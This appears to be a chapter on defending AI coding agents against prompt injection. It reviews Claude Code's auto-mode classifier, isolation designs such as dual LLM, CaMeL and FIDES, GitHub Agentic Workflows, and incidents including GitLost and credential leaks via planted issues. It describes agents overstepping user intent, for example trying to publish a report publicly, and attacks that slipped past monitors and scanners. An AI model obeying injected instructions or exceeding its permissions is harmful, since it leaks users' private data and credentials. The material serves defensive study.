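| Test of the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |

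The 17% comes from a small sample, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, asking the agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

Ambiguous requests may produce far more errors. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios from infrastructure work. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never reach the classifier. Asking a person can help most in these cases, because only the user can say what an ambiguous request meant.

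Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The test provides little evidence about the classifier, however, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

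Auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks whether a pull request would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. The agents that leaked screenshots had taken almost the same steps as Claude did in this case.

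Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

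Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A careful expert may catch what the classifier misses, but the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

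## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Claude Code's classifier never reads the planted issue, but the model whose calls it checks does. A more thorough design would keep the issue away from both. The proposal in the Supabase debate took this approach, with one model context reading the tickets, another querying the database, and ordinary code in between. A malicious ticket could then mislead only the context that has no access to the database.

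If the code passes the second model a summary of the tickets as text, and the model reads that text as part of its instructions, the attacker's words still reach it. Researchers have worked out several ways to prevent this, each of which limits what the agent can do.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison described the basic arrangement in 2023, two years before the Supabase leak. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, makes the tool calls and keeps their results in named variables.

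If the user wants to email someone whose address appears in a document, the privileged model has the quarantined model find the address, and the orchestrator stores it as $VAR. The privileged model then calls the email tool with $VAR as the recipient, and the orchestrator fills in the address when the call runs. Instructions hidden in the document reach only the quarantined model, which can't carry them out.

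The attacker can still influence the variable's contents. If text in the document causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the orchestrator will send the email there, even though the privileged model chose the right action.

### CaMeL's program and labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fixes which tools to call and how data moves between them. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

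The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file and these describe data. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

In an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. Anyone in the channel could post a false address for Bob. That wouldn't change the program, but the address's label would show that it came from channel messages, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients would stop the program from sending the message.

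### The GitHub case under CaMeL

The owner of pacman asked an agent to look at the project's open issues. Under CaMeL, the planning model might write this program:

```
issues = list_issues("ukend0464/pacman", state="open")
answer = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarise these issues: {issues}", str)
```

The request would then proceed as follows:

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the program before anyone fetches an issue.
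2. The interpreter fetches the issues, including the planted one. It stores them in a variable and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the issues. It may try to follow the planted instructions, but it has no tool for reading a private repository or opening a pull request.
4. The interpreter shows the answer to the owner.

The program contains no step that opens a private repository, so the leak can't happen even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction. The attacker might get the model to put a link to an outside server into the answer, but the link couldn't contain anything from the private repositories because the model received only public issues.

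The answer could still be false. It might include a claim that the project urgently needs a list of the author's other repositories. If the owner pastes that claim into a new request, it becomes a trusted instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed plan doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own prompt.

If the owner asks the agent to make whatever changes the issues describe, the planning model has to write the program without knowing what those changes are. One issue may need a one-line correction, and another a change to a library in a different repository. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks like this, in which the untrusted text specifies the actions, as ones the dual-model pattern can't solve. A CaMeL program can contain branches, so an issue can influence which of the prepared steps the interpreter runs, but it can't add a new one.

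The planning model could write a general program that sends each issue and pacman's code to the quarantined model, requests a corrected file, and opens a pull request with it. That might fix some simple bugs. But a coding agent normally runs the tests, reads the error message and decides where to look next. CaMeL's planning model doesn't receive the error or the code, so it would have to plan for all those decisions in advance. A malicious issue could also lead the quarantined model to write harmful code, which the program would then propose as a fix.

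The planted issue was a request for work, so an owner who says "do what the issues ask" has, taken literally, asked for the leak. Separating instructions from data can't help once the user has told the agent to treat the data as instructions. But if the labels mark a private repository as readable only by its owner, a policy can still block its contents from going into a public pull request, whatever prompted the attempt.

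### FIDES: reading at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model read untrusted text but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read it.

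Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both emails has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the readers would be Alex and Marco, and the agent could send the reply. Nobody in this example is an attacker, so the labels also protect against an agent's own mistakes.

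FIDES uses two kinds of policy. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision to take it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Developers can require both or, for tools that send data out, accept either one. If either is enough, a user can deliberately publish private data, but FIDES blocks the same transfer if a stranger's text could have prompted it. A tool server doesn't have the information to tell these two cases apart.

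To keep the context trusted, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted from then on, so the agent can no longer use tools that require a trusted context.

When a task depends on untrusted text, the planning model can receive a tightly restricted answer about the text instead of the text itself. For example, if a user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar, the planning model can send the quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker might invent a meeting or change its time, but a yes or no can't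 carry a new instruction. The policy has to allow the agent to act on this small piece of untrusted data.

The planning model could similarly have the quarantined model sort GitHub issues into a few categories, each with a prepared procedure. This would cover routine requests but not unusual bugs. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of the version they tested because most tasks in their benchmark didn't need them. Their results therefore don't show how well the idea works.

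### Six patterns

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, Debenedetti and others set out six patterns for building agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing by way of the results |
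| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles variables, and a quarantined model reads their contents | The values in the variables |
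| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The query that the model made from the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications. But Beurer-Kellner had told critics of the GitHub post that people want general agents, which may mean that people want something nobody yet knows how to secure.

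The paper's case study of a coding agent shows how much useful information a strict version can withhold from the agent. In the safest design, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a formal list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. An injection would be unlikely to survive this. But the agent would not see explanations, which make up most of a bug report, or examples from other people's code.

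### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. The table gives the number of successful injections and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
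| Labels and policies only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When the researchers switched the policies off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and continuing to use all its tools. The security therefore came from the policies, and the variables restored some of the usefulness lost by adding them. Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed about 84% of tasks without a defence, 42% with policies alone and 50% with FIDES.

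Many of the failures occurred because the policies worked as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks depended on data the agent had to read first, compared with 10% or less in the other two settings. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

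The zeros in the table depend partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the researchers inspected them by hand and decided they should not count. The researchers also had to label the benchmark's data themselves, and they marked every field that any of its attacks used as untrusted. The test therefore could not show what happens when someone labels a dangerous source as trusted. If the labels are correct, though, rewording the text doesn't help an attacker.

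Agents also completed fewer tasks with CaMeL in the *Ajar* comparison. Isolation can add running costs, because each query to a quarantined model is an extra model call. Microsoft's developer documentation suggests using a cheaper model for these queries and notes that the main model saves tokens by not reading long untrusted texts.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such designs shouldn't be compared with an undefended agent that never stops for approval, because in practice agents ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%.

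Prudentia gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid plans that would be blocked. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Its completion rate was slightly lower, at 73.2% against 75.7%.

The user gets fewer approval requests partly because they can vouch for a text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the researchers assumed that the user would catch any attack, and the studies of permission prompts give little reason to expect that. If the user overlooks an injection in the email, the agent will treat the injected text as trusted and may act on it without asking again.

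Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on a simulated copy of GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, where attackers had put instructions in issues. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of the 48 cases, depending on the model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in a similar number of steps. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read an issue to know what to do. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Prudentia would perform on a task like fixing a bug, where the agent does have to read the issue.

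### False answers and leaks the labels miss

Untrusted text can make a quarantined model give a wrong answer without causing a tool call that a policy would block. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions to produce an empty summary. The agent would then follow its plan correctly and send the empty summary to the user's colleague. A policy could also require the message's contents to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer send summaries of outside email.

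Private information can also escape through the agent's behaviour. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can work out from the order of its tool calls. For example, if an agent reads a private file and posts a public comment only when the file mentions a security flaw, the comment gives away that fact even if its text is harmless. The duration of a step and the size of a network message can reveal information too. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would essentially bar an agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

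*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related gap in CaMeL, which can miss information that comes from a branch the program did not take. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private file contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter skips the change and the variable keeps its public label, but anyone who sees "no" learns that the word is absent. The attacker doesn't write the program, so the leak occurs only if the planning model writes an unsafe one. *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write.

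Protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. That agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

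The first two agents followed their programs, but the first one put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the outside address. The proposal from the Supabase debate would fail in the same way if the code between the two models passed a summary of the tickets to the second model as part of its prompt.

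Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that ordinary test attacks rarely exploit the flaw, although an attacker who knows about it can target it. The fix reduced the number of tasks the system completed, but only modestly with the strongest models. The researchers ran CaMeL without its data policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating plans from untrusted text.

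Those policies also take work, because somebody has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call it applies to. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before any computer is cut off from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL may run a long investigation before the policy check fails.

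Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and tests rules such as

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation)),

which means that in every possible state, an isolated computer has the incident response team's approval. If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can then repair the program. The map can include paths that would never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe program. A language model can help translate a rule from ordinary English into logic, but the organisation still has to decide what the rule should be.

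### Labels have to come from somewhere

All these policies depend on correct labels. An agent application can't determine from an issue's text alone whether a stranger wrote it or whether the repository is private, but GitHub has both pieces of information.

Microsoft therefore worked with GitHub to add labels to the results that GitHub's tool server returns. The user turns them on with a line in the connection settings. The server marks issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has an experimental option that reads these labels and keeps a running label for the whole context.

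In the leak from ukend0464's account, the labels would have changed as follows.

| Agent's step | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reads the planted issue in pacman | Untrusted, public |
| Reads a private repository | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to open a public pull request | The policy stops the call |

An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, never combines untrusted content with private data, so it can continue without interruption. The check happens in the agent application, where Invariant Labs said the fix belonged, but GitHub had to change its tool server to make the check possible.

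The labels are rather coarse. Several of the functions that pkg.go.dev lists for assigning them, including those for lists of issues and file contents, base the label only on whether the repository is private. An issue by pacman's owner would therefore get the same untrusted label as one by a stranger, even though lockdown mode on the same server can distinguish the two. Everything in a private repository counts as trusted, so an attacker's text would be trusted too if it were in a customer's complaint that an employee pasted into an issue.

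GitHub's labels alone also can't protect an agent that uses other tool servers. Copilot CLI's experimental option doesn't yet support other servers, and it covers only some of GitHub's own tools. In leak B, the private data leaves by email. GitHub's labels would show that the context is untrusted and private, but the application would also need a rule for the email tool.

Leak C is harder to stop, because the attacker's instructions arrive by email and the data leaves in a public pull request. If the email has no label and the application treats it as trusted, reading the private repository makes the context trusted and private. A policy that blocks only the combination of untrusted and private would then allow the pull request. To prevent this, the application needs a label for the email or must treat unlabelled text as untrusted.

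Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the application and servers that supply no labels. Somebody has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol listed 18,770 active servers when Zhang and colleagues counted them, so doing this by hand for all of them would be a huge job. The gateway's developers also suggest inferring labels from the general descriptions that servers publish. For example, results from a tool that reaches the open web would be labeled untrusted, and those from one that requires a login would be labeled private. This approach is cautious and would cause many unnecessary interruptions.

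A policy may also need information from the server. Before an agent posts a message to a channel in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, one of the gateway's policies gets the list of channel members from the Teams server, because the label alone isn't enough to determine whether the message can be sent. The policy then compares the members with the message's permitted readers.

Some servers, such as Supabase's, may not have the information either. The agents that published internal screenshots on GitHub had made the screenshots themselves, so the application would have had to label them private because they came from private work.

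Developers who write their own tools can add the labels in the code. Microsoft includes FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so far only for Python. In the documentation's example, a malicious issue contains instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The tool that reads files labels its results as private, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user for approval.

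If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, but only the "untrusted" default is cautious. If the unlabeled tool reads secrets, the framework treats them as public, so the rule against posting private data doesn't apply to them. A separate rule against acting on untrusted text might still block the comment.

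GitHub currently puts its labels in a general-purpose field of the protocol, and applications ignore them unless they were built to look there. Microsoft plans to work with the protocol's community on a proposal for standard labels and policies.

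## How agent platforms with built-in defences fared under attack

GitHub controls the agent application, the tool server and the service on its own agent platform, GitHub Agentic Workflows, so it can act on labels there without waiting for a standard. The platform is a good test of Invariant Labs' claim that the fix belongs in the agent system. GitHub designed it on the assumption that attackers would mislead its agents.

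Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. A maintainer describes the job in plain English and adds a few settings, and a compiler turns these into a workflow. The agent then sorts issues, updates documentation or investigates a failed test without human supervision.

### GitHub's three layers

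GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) sets out a threat model in which an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over channels it isn't meant to use, and misuse the channels it is meant to use. GitHub's *Security Architecture* extends this to an attacker who controls everything in the agent's part of the system, but leaves out covert channels, such as the timing of a step, from which an observer could infer information.

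An ordinary Actions job is a dangerous place for such an agent, because every program in the job can read its credentials and contact any website. GitHub added three layers of protection:

- The substrate layer keeps the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment for running a program. The firewall, the key for the language model and the tool servers' tokens are in other containers.
- The configuration layer determines which components run, which websites the agent may contact and which token each component receives.
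- The planning layer divides a run into stages and fixes what each stage may pass to the next.

The agent can therefore use GitHub's tool server but cannot read the server's token. By default, it has read-only access to GitHub. To post a comment or propose a change, it submits a request to a component called safe outputs, which holds the request until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then checks whether the workflow's author allowed that type of action and whether the agent has kept to its limit, such as three pull requests per run. The software also removes credentials and unwanted web addresses from the text. A separate job with write permission carries out the requests that pass.

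Before that job starts, a second AI agent checks the proposed output for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches, and it can stop the workflow. This reviewer can't write to GitHub. But it uses the same AI engine as the first agent and reads output that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker may be able to mislead it too. Workflow authors can add conventional security scanners to this step.

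Holding back the agent's writes limits the harm it can do, but an agent that has read a stranger's issue can still propose a public comment. The strict principle behind the six design patterns of 2025 would prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action. GitHub also states in its documentation that the planning layer gives no protection if somebody grants the wrong permissions when creating a token or configuring a workflow.

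### Choosing whose text the agent reads

When GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June, it listed a further safeguard, the integrity filter. The filter limits what the agent may read according to how much the project trusts each item. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes five levels of trust.

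| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests and commits that are already part of the project's main code |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text by outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Text by anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Text by users the project has blocked |

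The workflow's author chooses the lowest acceptable level, and the filter hides everything below it. This is more flexible than the tool server's lockdown mode, which checks only whether the person who wrote the content may change the code. An agent that reviews code can be limited to merged work, but one that sorts new issues needs a lower level because strangers write many of them. GitHub Next suggests "unapproved" for that job, which hides content from unknown accounts but would let through content from an attacker who had contributed before.

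Maintainers can raise a single issue to "approved" with a label or, if the workflow allows it, an emoji reaction. That is much less work than approving every action, but a maintainer may give a polite issue a thumbs-up without thinking about what an agent will do with it. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides the approval.

Another setting limits which repositories the agent can read, even if its token covers more. The setting cannot widen the token's access.

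The filter is based on a theory of information flow similar to the one behind FIDES. Each item has an integrity label and a secrecy label, which names the private repository the item came from. But GitHub Next writes that the platform enforces only the integrity labels and just tracks secrecy for now, so the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". In March, GitHub had promised that controls based on whether a repository is public or private would arrive "in the coming months".

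### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026 by the security company Noma, describes a leak that took almost the same route as the GitHub case of 2025, from a public issue to a private repository and back to a public page. This time, no user had asked an agent to do anything.

Noma tested a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories, including private ones. Noma opened an issue that looked like an ordinary business request, and the agent replied with the contents of the README files from the public repository and a private one called testlocal. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attack also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

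The private file contained only a title and a short line of text. But the agent could have published anything its token allowed it to read, and an attacker would not have needed any access to the organisation.

The attacker would have needed someone to assign the issue, though. Levi writes that an automation did this, while MCP Directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned the issue themselves. Levi's tests also succeeded when other events triggered the agent, so a project that starts its agent as soon as someone opens an issue may be easier to attack.

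#### How the agent reached a private repository

MCP Directory, a website about tool servers, examined the workflow files that Noma had left public. The workflow requested permission to read code, issues and pull requests only in its own repository. That permission did not cover testlocal, which the agent reached through GitHub's tool server, using a separate personal access token with a broader scope.

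Several developers objected to Noma's account for this reason in comments under the test issue. Someone has to create such a token by hand, choose which repositories it can access and give it to the workflow. GitHub's documentation advises choosing as few as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also called the agent misconfigured.

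MCP Directory accepts the facts but replies that researchers always have to set up the condition they want to demonstrate. It says some organisations probably use one broad token for everything because that is convenient, but it has no count. GitLost therefore shows what happens to a workflow with such a token, but not how many workflows have one.

#### What the defences did

The workflow had most of GitHub's protections in place.

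| Defence | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | Kept the agent from changing testlocal, but not from reading it |
| Safe outputs | Limited the agent to one comment, with any contents |
| Removal of credentials | Had nothing to remove, because the README contained no credential |
| Threat detection | Let the comment through |
| Firewall | Did not apply, because the text left through GitHub's own comment function |
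| Integrity filter | Was part of the workflow, but did not withhold the issue |

The published files don't show the reason for the last result, because GitHub fills in the filter's level and its list of repositories when the workflow runs. The filter may also not have covered this issue. GitHub Next says the filter controls what comes through the tool server and GitHub's command-line tool, but a diagram in the platform's documentation shows the text of the triggering issue reaching the agent through a separate cleaning step. That step removes hidden characters and suspicious links, which a plainly worded request doesn't contain.

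#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the leak before making it public. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not yet added it. GitHub did not respond to questions from the technology site The Register. When MCP Directory wrote about the case, GitHub had not changed the code or issued a public statement, and the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

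GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, including to users of its free plan (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Agents still run with read-only access by default, and separate jobs handle writes. But according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections don't cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permission or add their own jobs.

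#### Model, permissions or output

The model, Claude Opus 4.6, revealed a private file to a stranger after Levi tried several variations. A newer model might have withstood more attempts. But the workflow was meant to answer issues, so the agent had to treat an outsider's questions as its task. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who makes this point and adds that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work if the input is supposed to be an instruction.

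The token was the more serious failure, as it clearly violated least privilege. As in the GitHub case of 2025, a token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak, and the filter's list of repositories could have stopped it too.

The output channel failed too, because safe outputs controlled the type of action without checking where the text came from. Some workflows need to read several private repositories, and for them a narrow token is no answer. GitHub's own theory contains a rule that would help. An agent may write to a place only if its secrecy label is contained in the label of that place:

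S(agent) ⊆ S(destination).

An agent that has read testlocal has the label {testlocal}, and a public comment has the empty label ∅. Since {testlocal} is not contained in ∅, the rule would block the comment, regardless of what the model had decided or how harmless the text looked to the reviewing agent. GitHub already attaches the labels, so it would only have to enforce the rule. The drawback is that an agent could not post anything publicly after reading something private, even if the post contained none of the private text.

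### Credentials within the agent's reach

GitLost exposed a file but no password or key, whereas an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 exposed credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan developed the attack, which he named "Comment and Control", with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked against three agents that run in GitHub Actions, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker writes a malicious pull request or issue, and the agent posts the stolen credentials on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them.

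Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code for flaws, published an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. Anyone holding the API key could use Anthropic's models at the owner's expense. The tool had put text from the pull request into the model's instructions without the usual markers separating trusted from untrusted text. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

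Google's Gemini CLI Action published a Gemini API key in a comment on an issue, and Google paid Guan a reward.

GitHub's Copilot Agent had three runtime defences. One was meant to hide credentials from the agent's commands, another scanned its output for secrets, and the third was a firewall. Guan got past all three and obtained four credentials, including a GitHub token. The first defence left credentials where the agent could still find them, and the scanner did not recognise them. The firewall did not stop the leak because the agent sent the credentials out in a code change, which it was allowed to submit.

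GitHub at first called this a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid a reward. The previous month, it had published plans to limit which jobs can use a credential and to give Actions a firewall for outgoing traffic.

That same month, GitHub had described how Agentic Workflows keeps credentials in separate containers. The Copilot Agent instead kept them on the machine where it ran and tried to hide them. An attacker who tricks the agent into looking for a key gains nothing if the key is in a container the agent can't reach. Noma's GitLost test did not try to steal keys, so it doesn't show whether the separation would withstand an attack like Guan's.

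### Safe decisions that add up to a leak

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in those companies' own repositories. He presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he used the companies' default configurations. Google's was the setup its documentation recommends for jobs that process untrusted text. The table gives the main risk in each agent and the response, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

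| Agent | Main risk | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | An attacker could run commands and steal credentials | Released several patches and assigned the flaw an entry in the public catalogue |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | An attacker could get around limits on commands, steal credentials and possibly tamper with software that others install | Rated the flaw 10.0 and changed which inputs the agent trusts when it runs without a user |
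| Codex (OpenAI) | Injected instructions could persist in a file that the agent reads later | Tightened its repositories' workflows and documented the file as untrusted |

Meged blames flaws in the agent application rather than the models. In his account, the injection only delivered the attack. For example, the application may approve a command because the command only reads data. A later step then publishes the output, as it does with every result by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they publish a secret. Invariant Labs described the same pattern in a sequence of tool calls, but here it occurs within one company's program, where the developers can see every step.

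OpenAI's case resembles the failure in the chain of three CaMeL agents, in which one agent's output became the next one's instructions. Codex has a sandbox that protects certain files, but one stage of a job could leave text in a shared folder, and the next stage would trust that text. Google's flaw was simpler: its program failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set.

Over several rounds, Meged reported flaws to Anthropic, Anthropic fixed them, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. He says the fixes were competent and each closed the hole he had reported. But in the last round he recovered secrets through a channel that had survived every earlier fix, required no connection to an outside server and left nothing in the logs. That casts doubt on GitHub's principle of logging everything, although he did not test GitHub's platform.

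He proposes that an application check again at the moment it uses something, rather than rely on an earlier approval. A read-only command is safe if its output stays in the agent's context but may be unsafe if the output goes to a public page. All three companies have released fixes, but eSecurity Planet warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be exposed.

### Two readings of these attacks

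One could conclude that fixes in the agent system fail in the same way as patches to a tool server. A tool server receives only separate calls, but the companies in these cases could see the whole run and still missed leaks. Anthropic's successive patches also look much like the contest between attackers and text filters. Because Meged used the companies' own configurations, careless users are not solely to blame.

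The other interpretation is that the agents had too much access and could publish too easily. This fits GitLost very well, because one broad token made the leak possible and the agent could put anything it had read into a public comment. It also fits the stolen credentials, if "too much access" includes what the vendors themselves placed within the agent's reach. A tool that reviews code and publishes its findings doesn't need to read the API key for its model.

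The second reading explains more of the evidence. The defences that failed, threat detection in GitLost and secret scanning in the Copilot Agent, both had to recognise dangerous text, and an attacker can change text until it passes. Limits on access did better where they existed. In GitLost, the agent could not modify the private repository and could post only the one comment that the workflow allowed. None of the reports describes an attack on a platform that enforced rules about where private data may go, as FIDES does.

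But this defence of the agent system goes too far if it attributes every failure to loose rules, because then no attack could ever count against the approach. Loose rules don't explain Google's flaw, since the operator had set a suitable restriction and the program didn't apply it. Developers can fix a bug like that, as they did in VS Code, but not a model's tendency to follow persuasive text. Anthropic's repeated rounds suggest that a complicated agent application may contain many such bugs.

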